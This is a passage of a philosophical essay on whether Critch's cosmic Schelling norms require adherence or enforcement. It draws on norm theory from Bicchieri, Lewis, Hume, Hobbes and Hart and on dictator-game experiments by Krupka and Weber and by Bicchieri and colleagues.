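This gives a way to test Critch's example. If people in those communities would abstain from premarital sex once they believed their neighbours abstained and expected the same of them, they have the conditional preference, and their norm exists even though it isn't followed. If they would not abstain even then, they have no social norm in Bicchieri's sense. They would write "bad" in the matching survey in both cases, but Bicchieri's account requires them to be willing to conform under the right conditions as well as to recognise the norm.

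Bicchieri's classification of beliefs also helps to show what recognition is. In the table, each type has an example from such a community.

| | Belief about the world or the act | Belief about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Not normative | Factual belief: "Premarital sex can lead to pregnancy" | Empirical expectation: "Most of my neighbours have premarital sex" |
| Normative | Personal normative belief: "Premarital sex is fine" | Normative expectation: "Most of my neighbours think premarital sex is bad" |

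One person can hold all four beliefs without contradiction. Recognition is the further belief that most of my neighbours would write "bad" if they were trying to match. This belief usually follows from the normative expectation, but it can remain after that expectation is gone. If I discover that my neighbours privately think premarital sex is fine, I may still expect them to write "bad", because everyone has heard the official teaching and knows that the others have heard it too.

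In 2013, Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood proposed instead that norms consist of normative attitudes, such as approval and disapproval, that people in a group hold and know one another to hold. On this account, too, a norm can exist when people fail to follow it, since they can disapprove of their own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises the role of accountability in their view. Norms make people answerable to each other, so that they can praise and blame one another for behaviour and attitudes, whether or not this produces effective coordination.

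A second test is whether people hold each other to account. If people in Critch's communities hid their affairs, made excuses when discovered and blamed others who were caught, they were still holding each other to the norm. If nobody had to explain themselves, "bad" was just the answer everybody knew to give. Critch's description is not detailed enough to tell which was the case. Civilisations that never meet cannot hold one another to account, so a cosmic norm could pass this test only within each civilisation.

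### Paying people to match moral ratings

Critch cites an experimental precedent for using matching games to identify norms, Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Krupka and Weber wanted to measure norms separately from behaviour. They define a social norm as a collective perception of how appropriate each possible action is, and they reasoned that people trying to match one another's moral ratings will draw on this shared perception.

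Their raters judged behaviour in the dictator game, in which a "dictator" divides money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give away any whole number of dollars. In a "bully" version, both people start with $5, and the dictator can give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, but a dictator who wants more than half must take money in the bully version and can just give less than $5 in the standard one.

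The 199 raters came from participant pools at three American universities. Each read about one of the two versions and rated every action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because it might have become a focal point itself. After the ratings, they drew one action at random and paid each rater who had given it the session's most common rating an extra $5 or $10, depending on the location. The raters were therefore answering the Schelling version of a moral question, with the other people in the session as the population.

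Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. These are the averages for seven of the eleven divisions:

| Dictator's and recipient's final amounts | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

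Raters agreed strongly about the equal split, which 83 percent of them called very appropriate in the standard version. They also treated taking money as worse than failing to give it, even when the final amounts were the same. They agreed least about dictators who gave away more than half.

A separate group of students then played the game for real money, putting the recipient's share in an envelope so that nobody could see how much they left. Krupka and Weber set aside the few dictators who gave away more than half. Of the remaining 48 in the standard version, 8 (17 percent) chose the equal split and 16 gave nothing, although more than four in five raters had recognised equal division as the most appropriate choice. This is the best experimental evidence that people can agree on a norm that most of them don't fully follow. It also counts against the idea that the raters were just predicting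 what dictators would do.

The norm still influenced behaviour. Nearly half of the dictators in the standard version gave between $1 and $4, although they could have kept everything without anyone knowing. The ratings also predicted how behaviour would change between versions. The gap in appropriateness between the equal split and every more selfish division was larger in the bully version, so Krupka and Weber expected more equal splits there, and 18 of 49 dictators (37 percent) split the money equally. They also expected dictators who kept more than half to keep everything more often in the bully version, and 52 percent did, compared with 40 percent in the standard version.

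To estimate how much the norm mattered, Krupka and Weber fitted a model in which people are more likely to choose an action with a higher score:

score = 0.656 × (dollars kept) + 1.858 × (appropriateness rating)

In the standard version, keeping all $10 scores 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07 and splitting equally scores 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90, so keeping everything is slightly more attractive. In the bully version, keeping everything scores 4.89 and splitting equally scores 5.01, so splitting is more attractive. The ratings of the two actions changed by only 0.10 and 0.06, which was enough to reverse the order because the scores were already close. The model implies that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate (2 × 1.858 ÷ 0.656).

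Krupka and Weber then applied the method to other researchers' earlier experiments. In one, dictators could leave with $10 before the recipient learned there had been a game. Raters judged leaving much less harshly (−0.07) than playing and keeping everything, and average sharing fell by about half when dictators had this option. The model fitted those data with an almost identical price for compliance, $5.68. In another experiment, where dictators had only $5 to divide, the price was $2.67, and a model fitted to the $10 games predicted too much fairness. Krupka and Weber caution that higher stakes would probably require different weights and that games involving trust or reciprocity might be more complicated.

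The experiment is limited as evidence for premise 3 because its raters shared a culture in which equal division is a familiar practice. They had seen people share, and had probably seen others criticise those who did not. The experiment shows that recognition can be much more common than full adherence in one setting, but not that people could recognise a norm that almost nobody anywhere had followed, which Critch's 1 percent case requires.

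### Whether people match on the norm or on something else

A matching game rewards any agreement, so raters might coordinate on a cue that has nothing to do with morality. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested this by adding a rival cue. They placed a face above each of the four ratings, from a frowning red one for "very socially inappropriate" to a smiling green one for "very socially appropriate". In one condition, they made the green face larger than the others.

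In an initial check of the cue's strength, people saw only the four faces and earned money for choosing the most popular one, and 88 percent chose the enlarged green face. Even when all four faces were the same size, 78 percent chose the green one. Some participants' comments suggested that they associated its happy expression with winning the money.

Then 773 American participants rated how socially appropriate the actions in a $10 dictator game were. They used a scale with no faces, with faces of equal size, or with an enlarged green face above "very socially appropriate". The table gives the percentage who chose that rating.

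| Amount given | No faces | Equal faces | Enlarged green face |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| $5 | 86 | 81 | 80 |
| $10 | 37 | 53 | 52 |

A cue that 88 percent of people followed when they had no other basis for choosing had practically no effect on how people rated giving nothing. Fallucchi and Nosenzo found no significant distortion for any action that left the recipient with half or less, although their sample was large enough to detect small effects. For gifts of $8 or more, which raters disagreed about even without faces, both sets of faces significantly increased the share of "very appropriate" ratings.

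So players match on a norm when it is clear and otherwise turn to other cues. If this holds beyond humans, Critch's method should be most reliable for questions with an obvious base case, such as stealing, and less reliable for questions where Critch already hesitates. On the less clear questions, even the pleasant sound of the word "good" might attract players, as the green face did.

In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) tested the method by collecting ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties. The ratings did not depend on the person's role, so people who stood to gain from breaking the norm recognised it as well as anyone else.

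The other test varied the population that raters had to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, asked students born inside and outside the United States to rate tipping and punctuality, where norms are known to differ between countries. Describing an earlier version of this work, Krupka and Weber reported that foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from their home country, and that the differences fitted the norms of those countries. The same student could therefore recognise two conflicting norms, and could hardly have fully endorsed both. This is good evidence that people can recognise a norm without endorsing it, and it also shows that they can adjust their answers to a specified population. But these students had lived in both places, and nobody has comparable experience of the cosmic population.

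### Shared mistakes about what others value

None of these tests rules out that people match on a norm because they are wrong about each other. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group share a mistaken belief about what the others think or would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1972 report by the psychologist Robyn Dawes on landlords who were asked about renting to unmarried couples. All of them said they would, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, people willing to give blood for free tend to expect others to donate only for money.

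If the landlords had tried to match each other's answers, their estimate of one half would have given them little basis for choosing between accepting and refusing. A slightly more pessimistic estimate would have made refusing the focal answer, even though everyone in the group was willing to accept.

Suppose that 90 of 100 villagers think some practice is fine and would say so in a private poll, but each villager believes that 70 of the others think it is bad. In a matching game, all of them would say "bad" and win the prize. Winning would give them no reason to doubt their belief about their neighbours, and might strengthen it. Their mistake about what the others value leads them to predict correctly what the others will say. They therefore recognise the norm in the full sense, since they know that "bad" is the focal answer.

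Whether the villagers have a norm depends on which account one accepts. Krupka and Weber treat a norm as a collective perception, which can be mistaken. Bicchieri holds that people act on what they believe others approve of, so the false belief can sustain a norm if the villagers also have the conditional preference. She reports that behaviour correlates more reliably with beliefs about a group's approval than with people's own moral views, so such errors matter in practice. Brennan and colleagues maintain that a norm consists of attitudes people really hold, in which case the villagers only appear to have one.

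The same uncertainty affects Critch's example of premarital sex, which fits at least three situations. People may have sincerely thought it was bad but given in to temptation. They may privately have thought it was fine while wrongly believing that their neighbours disapproved. Or they may all have known that hardly anyone disapproved but still remembered their community's official answer. The matching survey would produce "bad" in all three situations, but publishing an honest private poll would surprise people only in the second, where it might change both their answers and their behaviour.

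To tell these situations apart, a researcher would have to ask each person both for their own view and for the answer they expect from others. Krupka and Weber paid only for the second answer, so we cannot tell from their ratings how many raters personally thought an equal split was right.

Members of the cosmic population might be less prone to some of these errors, because they have no public behaviour or official teachings to misread. They would have to estimate each other's answers by reasoning about what civilisations need, but they could not correct a mistake by asking. If most of them privately saw nothing wrong with stealing but assumed that the others thought it was wrong, "stealing is bad" would still be the cosmic focal answer. We would then be mistaken to infer from it that most intelligent beings value respect for one another's boundaries.

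## Adherence as a condition of focality

If everyone in a population would write "bad" about stealing in a matching game, but they all steal from one another every day, many people would say the population has no norm against stealing. On this view, a norm exists only where people follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account with this requirement in *Convention* (1969). According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), his account is arguably still the received view of convention in philosophy.

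### Conformity in Lewis's account

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people rang back, or both waited, they would not reconnect. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. The opposite rule would have worked almost as well, but once enough people followed the first one, everybody had a reason to keep to it.

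Lewis's definition generalises from such cases. Take a population P and a situation S that its members face repeatedly. A pattern of behaviour R is a convention in P if and only if, whenever S arises:

1. all members of P act as R requires;
2. each of them expects the rest to do so;
3. each of them wants to act as R requires provided that the rest do, because S is a coordination problem and general conformity to R solves it.

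Lewis offers this as a rough first definition. The people of Oberlin only "usually" conformed, so occasional lapses do not abolish a convention. But Lewis kept the first condition in his 1975 restatement, which the course notes *Defining convention* summarise. Bicchieri's account allows a norm to exist while nobody complies with it, but Lewis treats a convention as a regularity, which cannot exist if nobody follows it.

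Conformity also explains where people's expectations come from. Someone who has driven all over the United States and seen everyone keep right can infer that an approaching driver has seen much the same, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars. Each driver who conforms adds to the evidence, and the resulting expectation gives the next driver a reason to conform.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, David Hume, whose eighteenth-century analysis influenced Lewis, held that property arises from a convention of leaving people in possession of what they have acquired. On his view, there is no property to steal until people conform to that convention. Critch's definition of stealing has a similar consequence, since a thief must upset expectations about who controls what. If nobody had ever respected anyone's control of anything, such expectations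 could exist only where owners were strong enough to hold on to their goods, and taking things from anyone else would not count as stealing.

An opponent of Critch can make a strong case from these points. Norms matter because they let people rely on one another's conduct. Past conduct is the best evidence of future conduct, whereas people can write "bad" on a form without giving anything up. Where everyone steals, nobody can rely on anyone, whatever they would write, so they lack what makes a norm worth having.

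This case is convincing about conduct, but Lewis's definition does not settle whether "stealing is bad" can be a focal answer. Lewis's conventions are arbitrary, because a different solution would also have worked. Critch argues that the norm against stealing is not arbitrary, because civilisations need something like it. So it might not be a convention in Lewis's sense even if everybody followed it. Hume's point implies that theft requires some respect for possession, or some force, but not that either must be common. A single orderly civilisation would provide examples of theft, and players in the cosmic game could use an imaginary one.

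### What is verbal in the dispute about "norm"

Wei Dai relied only partly on the dictionary in doubting that a cosmic Schelling norm is really a norm. Dai suggested that cosmic focal answers probably exist "in platonic space" but that most are not norms in reality, partly because most beings are not trying to converge on the question. Dai also appealed to Critch's own view that the meaning of a phrase should follow from the meanings of its words. If that is right, a cosmic Schelling norm ought to be a norm, just as a red car is a car.

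Critch accepted the principle and replied that cosmic Schelling norms satisfy it, since a norm in Critch's sense is a type of statement and needs no adherents, just as the empty set is a set without members. In this sense, "it's good for women to vote" and "it's bad for women to vote" are both norms, and both have had real support. Critch suspected that by an actual norm Dai meant a prevalent one, and agreed that people usually think of prevalent norms as examples.

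Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a norm. Where Dai would say that a statement is not an actual norm, Critch can say that it is a norm with hardly any adherents, and neither has to change their mind about how often beings steal.

Critch's translation leaves out whether the norm binds anyone. A practice can be common without binding anyone, as brushing one's teeth is, and a principle might bind even people who ignore it, as many would say a promise does. So both sides could agree on the number of adherents and still disagree about whether the focal answer gives anyone a reason to act. Critch concedes in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that people can identify a cosmic norm and still fail to act on it.

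The dispute also affects prediction, since Critch suggests that cosmic norms are relevant to the principles we should expect from civilisations we might one day meet. The number of adherents is crucial to such predictions. A traveller who knows only that "bad" is the focal answer knows what the hosts would say in a matching game, but not whether they are likely to steal from the ship. Critch's guess that almost every cosmic norm has some adherents is a factual claim, but a weak one, since a large enough population will contain a few adherents of almost anything.

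### Prevalence in the argument about stealing

Critch seems to rely on adherence when estimating that most civilisations have some norm against stealing, but to dismiss it when suggesting that 1 percent adherence could be enough.

These claims are consistent if prevalence is just one of the possible starting points for convergence. The essay describes two. If most members of the cosmic population already think stealing is bad, for reasons that are easy to understand, players can use that fact as visitors to Paris use the popularity of the Eiffel Tower. Players can also start from a short argument that the norm would be useful. Critch's general principle about cosmic norms mentions only the argument.

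But the two starting points are not independent. Critch expects norms against stealing to be common *because* they help civilisations survive and grow, so finding that such a norm is rare would be some evidence that it does not help. Suppose a player is 90 percent sure that a norm is helpful and then learns that only 1 percent of beings follow it. If the player thinks a helpful norm had a 5 percent chance of being that rare, and an unhelpful one a 50 percent chance, their confidence should fall to about 47 percent (0.045 ÷ 0.095). The short argument would then be a much less obvious basis for agreement.

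How damaging this is depends on how closely a norm's usefulness and prevalence go together. In human societies the connection is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular, and that the enormous harm corruption does to a society is not enough to make it reform, even when it is close to collapse. One commenter on Critch's essay had a similar worry that civilisations in general, rather than actively seeking improvements that benefit everyone, might just stumble from one cultural innovation to another until they found something that worked well enough.

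A loose connection between usefulness and prevalence makes the 1 percent case more plausible, because a useful norm could easily be rare and its rarity would count little against it. It also weakens the first step of the argument about stealing, because usefulness would no longer be a good reason to expect prevalence. Critch does not need that conclusion, because the players need to notice that a norm against stealing would be useful, and to expect one another to notice it, but they do not need to believe that most civilisations have adopted one.

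### Whether an imagined benefit is enough to start from

Lewis argues that people can coordinate using a precedent that never happened. Suppose I tell you a story about people who became separated in the subway and happened to meet again at Charles Street. If you and I are separated in the same way the next day, we might both go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true or either of us believed it. A "fictive precedent", as Lewis calls it, can guide us as well as a real one, provided that each of us knows the story and expects the other to know it.

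The argument against stealing could work in the same way. Players would compare a civilisation that respects boundaries with one that does not, and neither has to exist. But I told you the subway story, and nobody has given the members of the cosmic population this comparison. Each would have to think of it alone and trust the others to do the same.

Lewis also points out that any precedent resembles a new situation in countless ways, and is useful only because people tend to notice the same resemblances. Beings with very different minds may not notice the same ones. This is less of a problem when there are only two possible answers, because different resemblances can support the same choice. One player might think of chemical pathways in a cell, another of computer processes that share memory, and a third of something no human has considered. If all three comparisons favour "bad", the players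 will give the same answer despite having thought of different things.

A more serious difficulty is that a norm can be useful if everyone follows it but leave its followers worse off if hardly anyone does. In the version of the neighbours' game where a thief gains 2, if only 1 percent of beings respect boundaries and are scattered at random, respecting earns 0.03 on average and taking earns 1.01. A player could then give a short argument that the norm would help everybody if they all followed it, and another that following it now is foolish.

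Critch's 1 percent case avoids this difficulty by assuming that the few adherents gain a little from the norm. This is reasonable if they live together. One percent of the cosmic population could consist of whole civilisations whose members nearly all respect boundaries, and each member would then earn close to 3. Adherence can therefore be rare across the cosmos but common wherever the norm has any benefit. Without such groups, the benefit would be entirely hypothetical, and the players would have to agree on what would happen in a world none of them had seen.

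### When everyone knows that the norm is broken

If it were common knowledge that most beings steal, players would have a cue that competes with the short argument, because they might reason that thieves approve of theft and will therefore say "good". But theft can be widespread without any norm in favour of it, and Lewis's work helps to explain why.

For Lewis, a convention requires that nobody wants to change their own behaviour and that nobody wants anyone else to change theirs. In one of his examples, people dress like the majority but would like a few others to dress differently so that they can sneer at them, so their similar clothes are not a genuine convention. Mutual taking in the neighbours' game fails the same test. Neither neighbour gains by stopping alone, but each would earn 2 instead of 1 if the other stopped. Mutual respect passes, since neither wants the other to start taking.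 Even a population in which everybody steals can therefore contain many people who would like everybody else to stop, which gives "bad" an advantage that counting thieves would not reveal.

Critch's example of premarital sex also suggests that an answer can remain focal despite widespread violations. A critical commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argued that the focal answer depends on public knowledge, so it may not change even when individuals privately reach a different view. By the same reasoning, known violations change the answer only if they change what people expect one another to say.

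Known violations have a more direct effect on conduct. If both neighbours know that 60 percent of people respect each other's stores, a neighbour who does the same earns 1.8 on average, and one who steals earns 1.6. If they know that only 30 percent do, the averages are 0.9 for respecting and 1.3 for stealing. People who would otherwise have held back now have a reason to steal, so the proportion who respect boundaries falls further.

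### Experiments on what people do and what they approve of

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, studied what happens when what people expect others to do conflicts with what they expect others to approve of, as it may in cities with high crime. Using the dictator game, they manipulated dictators' expectations about how other dictators would act and what other dictators thought was right, making each either more selfish or more fair.

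When what dictators expected others to do conflicted with what they thought others approved of, their choices depended significantly on the behaviour they expected. Perceived approval had no significant effect once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for expected behaviour. Approval may still matter in some cases, since Krupka and Weber's ratings of appropriateness did predict how dictators behaved. People may rely on approval when they have little information about behaviour and discount it when they learn that others are ignoring it, which would reconcile the results. Bicchieri and Xiao's results are more relevant to focal conduct because it depends on what agents expect others to do.

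In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (2022), Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues studied how compliance changes as people watch one another. Each participant chose a charity, and both started with 100 units, worth $10. The participant could give the charity up to 100 units, take up to 100 from it, or do neither. Separate groups of 219 students and 464 people recruited online judged these actions, some of them in a matching game like Krupka and Weber's. They rated giving as most appropriate and taking as least. The students also expected others to follow the norm.

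Yet when 842 other students made their first decision, without knowing what anyone else had done, 42 to 45 percent in each condition took money. They then made 19 more decisions in fixed groups of two or four. Some learned nothing about the others' decisions, and some saw all of them. A third set also saw whether each group member had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series, which gave them a small sign of who was like them. No decision affected what other participants or their charities earned, and nobody could punish anyone.

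The table gives the change in the average amount transferred to the charity, in units, between the first decision and the later ones. A negative number means participants gave less or took more.

| Participants | Saw nothing | Saw decisions | Saw decisions and baseball answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −4.9 | −21.9 | −7.5 |
| Those who first gave | −13.1 | −51.2 | −21.7 |
| Those who first left the amounts unchanged | −13.0 | −30.8 | −20.1 |
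| Those who first took | +4.4 | −3.8 | +6.9 |

Seeing others' decisions mainly changed the behaviour of people who had followed the norm. Initial givers who saw nothing also became less generous, but the decline was 38 units larger among those who could watch. Bad examples also had more effect than good ones. Participants transferred about 0.24 units less for every unit that the rest of the group had taken on average in the previous round, while giving by the others had no significant effect.

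Participants who also saw the baseball answers transferred 0.12 units less for each unit others had taken and 0.20 more for each unit others had given. Their overall compliance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw nothing. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that attributing this entirely to similarity would require a further condition in which the experimenters assigned the labels at random.

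Violations can also weaken recognition of the norm. In another experiment, with 174 students, Bicchieri and colleagues found evidence that watching people take money makes observers think others disapprove of it less. *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the decline mainly to changes in beliefs about the norm. The published version presents these changes as part of the explanation. This matters for focal answers as well as conduct, because people who think disapproval is fading have less reason to expect others to write "bad".

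The decline also occurs outside charitable giving. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* lists related laboratory evidence on dictator games, gift exchange, lying, investment and public goods contributions. But the participants were all humans responding to people they could observe, usually with small sums at stake, and civilisations that never meet could not observe one another's behaviour.

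### What adherence contributes to answers and to conduct

A focal answer does not require adherence. Adherence is often the easiest evidence of what others will say, but a story, a teaching or a short argument can take its place. The experiments on erosion suggest that these substitutes are more likely to fail when violations are visible, because seeing violations can change beliefs about what others approve of. The risk should be greatest for norms whose base case is already hard to see. When Fallucchi and Nosenzo's raters disagreed about very generous gifts, even a smiling face influenced their answers, and common knowledge that nearly everyone breaks a norm is a far more relevant cue. "Stealing is bad" might survive such knowledge because the argument for it is short, but a norm about sexuality or punishment might not.

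For conduct to be focal, agents must expect each other to adhere to it now, but they need not have adhered to it before. Two people who know the Charles Street story can both go there although nobody has ever done so, and two civilisations could in principle respect each other's boundaries at their first meeting because each expected the other to know the argument against stealing. The conduct can last only if each side does what the other expects. If one side held back from stealing and the other didn't, the first would have little reason to hold back again.

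Full confidence that the other side will follow the norm does not always give a player reason to follow it too. In the version of the neighbours' game in which a thief gains 4, a player gains more by stealing in a single encounter, whatever the neighbour does.

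## Enforcement as a condition of focality

A large enough penalty would deter such a player. Victims can often impose one themselves by retaliating or calling on their friends. If a norm needs enforcement, it should fail most clearly where the victims can do neither, and a commenter on Critch's essay raised this case.

### The exchange about powerless beings

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* lists moral questions with Critch's guesses at their cosmic focal answers. One question is whether it is good or bad to irrevocably exclude a class of intelligent systems, such as humans or AIs, from one's potential coordination partners. Critch's guess is "bad". The commenter, replying in the same format, answered "good" to the question of whether it is good or bad to deny moral consideration to sentient beings "with no effective power" and exploit them without limit for one's own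 ends.

Critch's question is easier, because anyone who excludes a potential partner loses what that partner might have offered. But if a being has no effective power, an exploiter can take whatever the being has without offering anything in return.

Critch doubted the commenter's answer, unless "no effective power" meant that no powerful being anywhere was willing to defend the victims. Critch suggested that sentient beings generally want "some kind of cosmic insurance contract" in case they become powerless. They therefore want a norm against merciless exploitation, want it enough to say so, and expect most others to say so too. Critch was less sure of this than of the verdict on stealing, and was not at all confident about how widely beings follow the norm, but hoped that many do.

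The commenter accepted the narrower reading but thought it made little difference. They said that plenty of sentient beings have no powerful defender, and that nobody has come to make humans on Earth behave better. If beings do not follow the norm, they added, this is presumably because nobody powerful enough is willing to enforce it. Critch answered that a norm can be the focal answer without being widely enforced or followed, and gave the example of premarital sex. The commenter replied that what mattered was adherence, not a theoretical focal answer, and asked whether Critch thought the narrower claim was also false.

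The commenter's remark about enforcement is true almost by definition, because a "sufficiently" powerful and willing enforcer is one who can make others comply. But the remark does not show that beings comply only when somebody makes them. Most dictators in Krupka and Weber's standard dictator game gave something away in secret.

Critch's "unless" was a larger concession than the insurance argument requires. The wish for insurance does not depend on whether today's victims have a defender, and beings that imagine having no defender have the most reason to want protection. If the argument works, "bad" is the focal answer even when nobody will defend the victims. The commenter could still be right that the powerful exploit undefended beings everywhere.

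### The insurance argument

Critch stated the argument in a single sentence, but it has several steps:

1. Any sentient being might one day become powerless.
2. A powerless being would want others not to exploit it without mercy.
3. A norm against such exploitation would give it some protection.
4. Sentient beings therefore generally want the norm, enough to call merciless exploitation "bad".
5. Each of them can work out that the others have the same reason, so "bad" is the focal answer.

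The first step resembles an argument in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which imaginary people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will occupy. Each has a reason to protect the worst off because each might be among them. Critch's beings, however, may know how strong they are. They are uncertain only about the future, and some have much less to fear from it than others.

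Suppose a civilisation gains 2 by exploiting weaker ones now, but would lose 100 if it became powerless and others exploited it. Under a norm against exploitation that everyone followed, it would give up the 2 and avoid an expected loss of 100 times its chance of becoming powerless. The norm leaves it 8 better off if that chance is 10 percent, but 1 worse off if the chance is 1 percent. So a strong civilisation does not have to be certain of its future to reject the norm. Even if no civilisation can rule out meeting a stronger one, a remote possibility is reason enough to accept the norm only if the potential loss is huge. At odds of one in a thousand, the loss would have to exceed 2,000.

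Enforcement matters most in the third step. A homeowner whose house burns down can sue an insurer that won't pay, but a being that loses its power also loses the means to make anyone honour the contract. Its protection then depends on others who are still strong and willing to act. The commenter is right that the insurance may be worthless without enforcers. But beings can want protection that nobody will provide, and "bad" can be the focal answer as long as they expect one another to want that protection.

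The fourth step also gives a being more reason to endorse the norm than to follow it. A being that fears it will become weak benefits if others are merciful when that happens, but its own mercy today does not guarantee theirs. It does best if it calls exploitation bad, keeps exploiting, and hopes that others are kinder. It has a selfish reason to be merciful only if its future protectors will know and care how it behaved.

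### A civilisation that will never be weak

The first step is false for a civilisation that controls its whole galaxy and knows it will never lose power, so following the norm lowers its payoff by 2 and brings it nothing in return. Critch's earlier essay *Acausal normalcy* discusses cooperation between civilisations that never interact. In a comment on it, a reader suspected that a being that knew it was all-powerful would have no interest in cooperating.

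An invincible civilisation would still say "bad" in the matching game if it expected most other players to. If invincible beings are 10 percent of the cosmic population and the other 90 percent want insurance, the invincible beings can identify the focal answer just by recognising what the others want, even if they have no selfish reason to endorse or follow the norm.

If invincible beings made up 80 percent of the population, the outcome would be less certain. Most players would have no use for insurance, and all players would know this. The minority's argument could still decide the outcome if the majority were close to indifferent, but not if the majority leaned towards "good" because they benefited from exploitation.

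The result also depends on whether the victims have a vote. If a galaxy contains ten powerless beings for every powerful one, and all of them can understand the question, ten in eleven have an immediate reason to say "bad". An exploiter might reply that its victims are not intelligent enough to count, or do not belong to any civilisation.

In the draft notes *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes norms as developing through agreements in which powerful or prestigious individuals and coalitions have a greater say. He asks whether this leaves the weak at the mercy of the strong, and suggests several ways in which norms protecting the weak could still arise. An elite faction might offer the wider population a deal to gain its support against a rival faction. People with altruistic inclinations might back such norms, or the norms might develop unplanned from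 earlier ones. Those who care about the weak can also help them directly, even when no norm requires it.

Two of these routes depend on someone with influence needing allies or caring about the weak. But in Critch's game, a powerless being's answer counts as much as a conqueror's. The commenter's "good" is more plausible as a guess about the result of bargaining among the powerful than about the result of counting every being's answer equally.

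### Covenants, commands and rules

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words". If two people agree to an exchange, whoever has to perform first has no assurance that the other will follow, unless some power above them both can compel it.

Hobbes thought that people need enforcement to follow the laws of nature, but not to recognise them. In his view, reason reveals these laws, such as seeking peace and keeping covenants, and even people with no time or talent for philosophy can check their conduct against a simple test: do not do to another what you would not want done to yourself. The laws always oblige people to want everyone to observe them, but they oblige people to act accordingly only when it is reasonably safe, because someone who kept faith while nobody else did would become prey to the rest.

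Hobbes's case for a common power also assumes a rough equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or in alliance with others, so everyone has something to fear. He argued that a person with irresistible power would have had no reason to refrain from ruling everyone else as they saw fit. The civilisation that will never be weak is in that position.

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the jurist John Austin defined a law as a command, backed by the threat of harm, from a sovereign whom most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody. Nations have no sovereign above them, so Austin classed the rules between them as "positive morality", which general opinion sets and enforces, rather than as law in the strict sense. A cosmic norm would not be law by this standard either, and civilisations that cannot communicate lack even a shared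 opinion to enforce it.

H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Austin's theory does not distinguish a legal system from a gunman. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. For Hart, an obligation requires a rule that people use as a standard to guide their own conduct and criticise one another's. He also argued that a rule cannot be just a prediction of punishment, because a court gives the breach as its *reason* for punishing, and an offender who is certain to escape has still broken the rule.

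Hart's second point implies that a norm cannot consist of its own enforcement, because the norm must exist before anyone can violate or enforce it. But Hart does not go as far as Critch. For Hart, a rule exists in a group only if members use it as a standard, and it imposes an obligation only when serious social pressure supports it. Civilisations that never meet cannot criticise one another, so Hart would probably not have counted the cosmic focal answer as a rule of cosmic society.

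The pressure Hart had in mind need not come from officials. Bostrom treats law, morality and custom as broadly the same kind of thing, policed in different ways. Formal institutions enforce law. People meet moral violations with anger and indignation, and breaches of custom with disdain. Violators police themselves too, through remorse for moral violations and embarrassment for breaches of custom. On this account, norms also include duties to sanction violators, for instance through gossip or exclusion.

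If remorse and gossip count as enforcement, very few human norms are unenforced. The communities in Critch's example may have enforced their norm about premarital sex to some extent by talking about who had broken it. A civilisation could also enforce a norm on itself through its members' remorse. This broad meaning makes it more plausible that norms need enforcement, but the commenter needed the narrower one, in which somebody powerful protects the weak from others.

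Bostrom also locates moral norms between what people say and what they punish, as the rules that would describe people's reactions after slight idealisation, such as correcting an obvious factual error. If your neighbours condemn you because they have mistaken you for someone else, their reaction is not evidence of a norm against what you did. Bostrom warns against idealising much further, because it does not help you today that your critics would change their minds after a million years of reflection. Critch's focal answer is heavily idealised, since it assumes common knowledge across the cosmos, and it may have little to do with what anyone would be punished for.

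### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. They would have to immediately give up anything we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

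This follows from Hume's view of property as a convention, because a creature that cannot take anything from us cannot offer restraint in return for ours. Suppose that in the neighbours' game B cannot steal, and A earns 3 by respecting B's store and 4 by taking from it. Repeating the game does not change A's incentive to steal, because B cannot retaliate by stealing later.

The norm "stealing is bad" may not protect the creatures in Hume's case. Creatures that always lose what they have will come to expect it, so taking from them might not count as stealing under Critch's definition. They would need a separate norm of mercy, much like Hume's duty of humanity. Critch proposed a separate norm in reply to the commenter, but was less confident about it.

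People can also be wrong about who is powerless, sometimes because it suits them. Hume observed that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that the Indians were powerless, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

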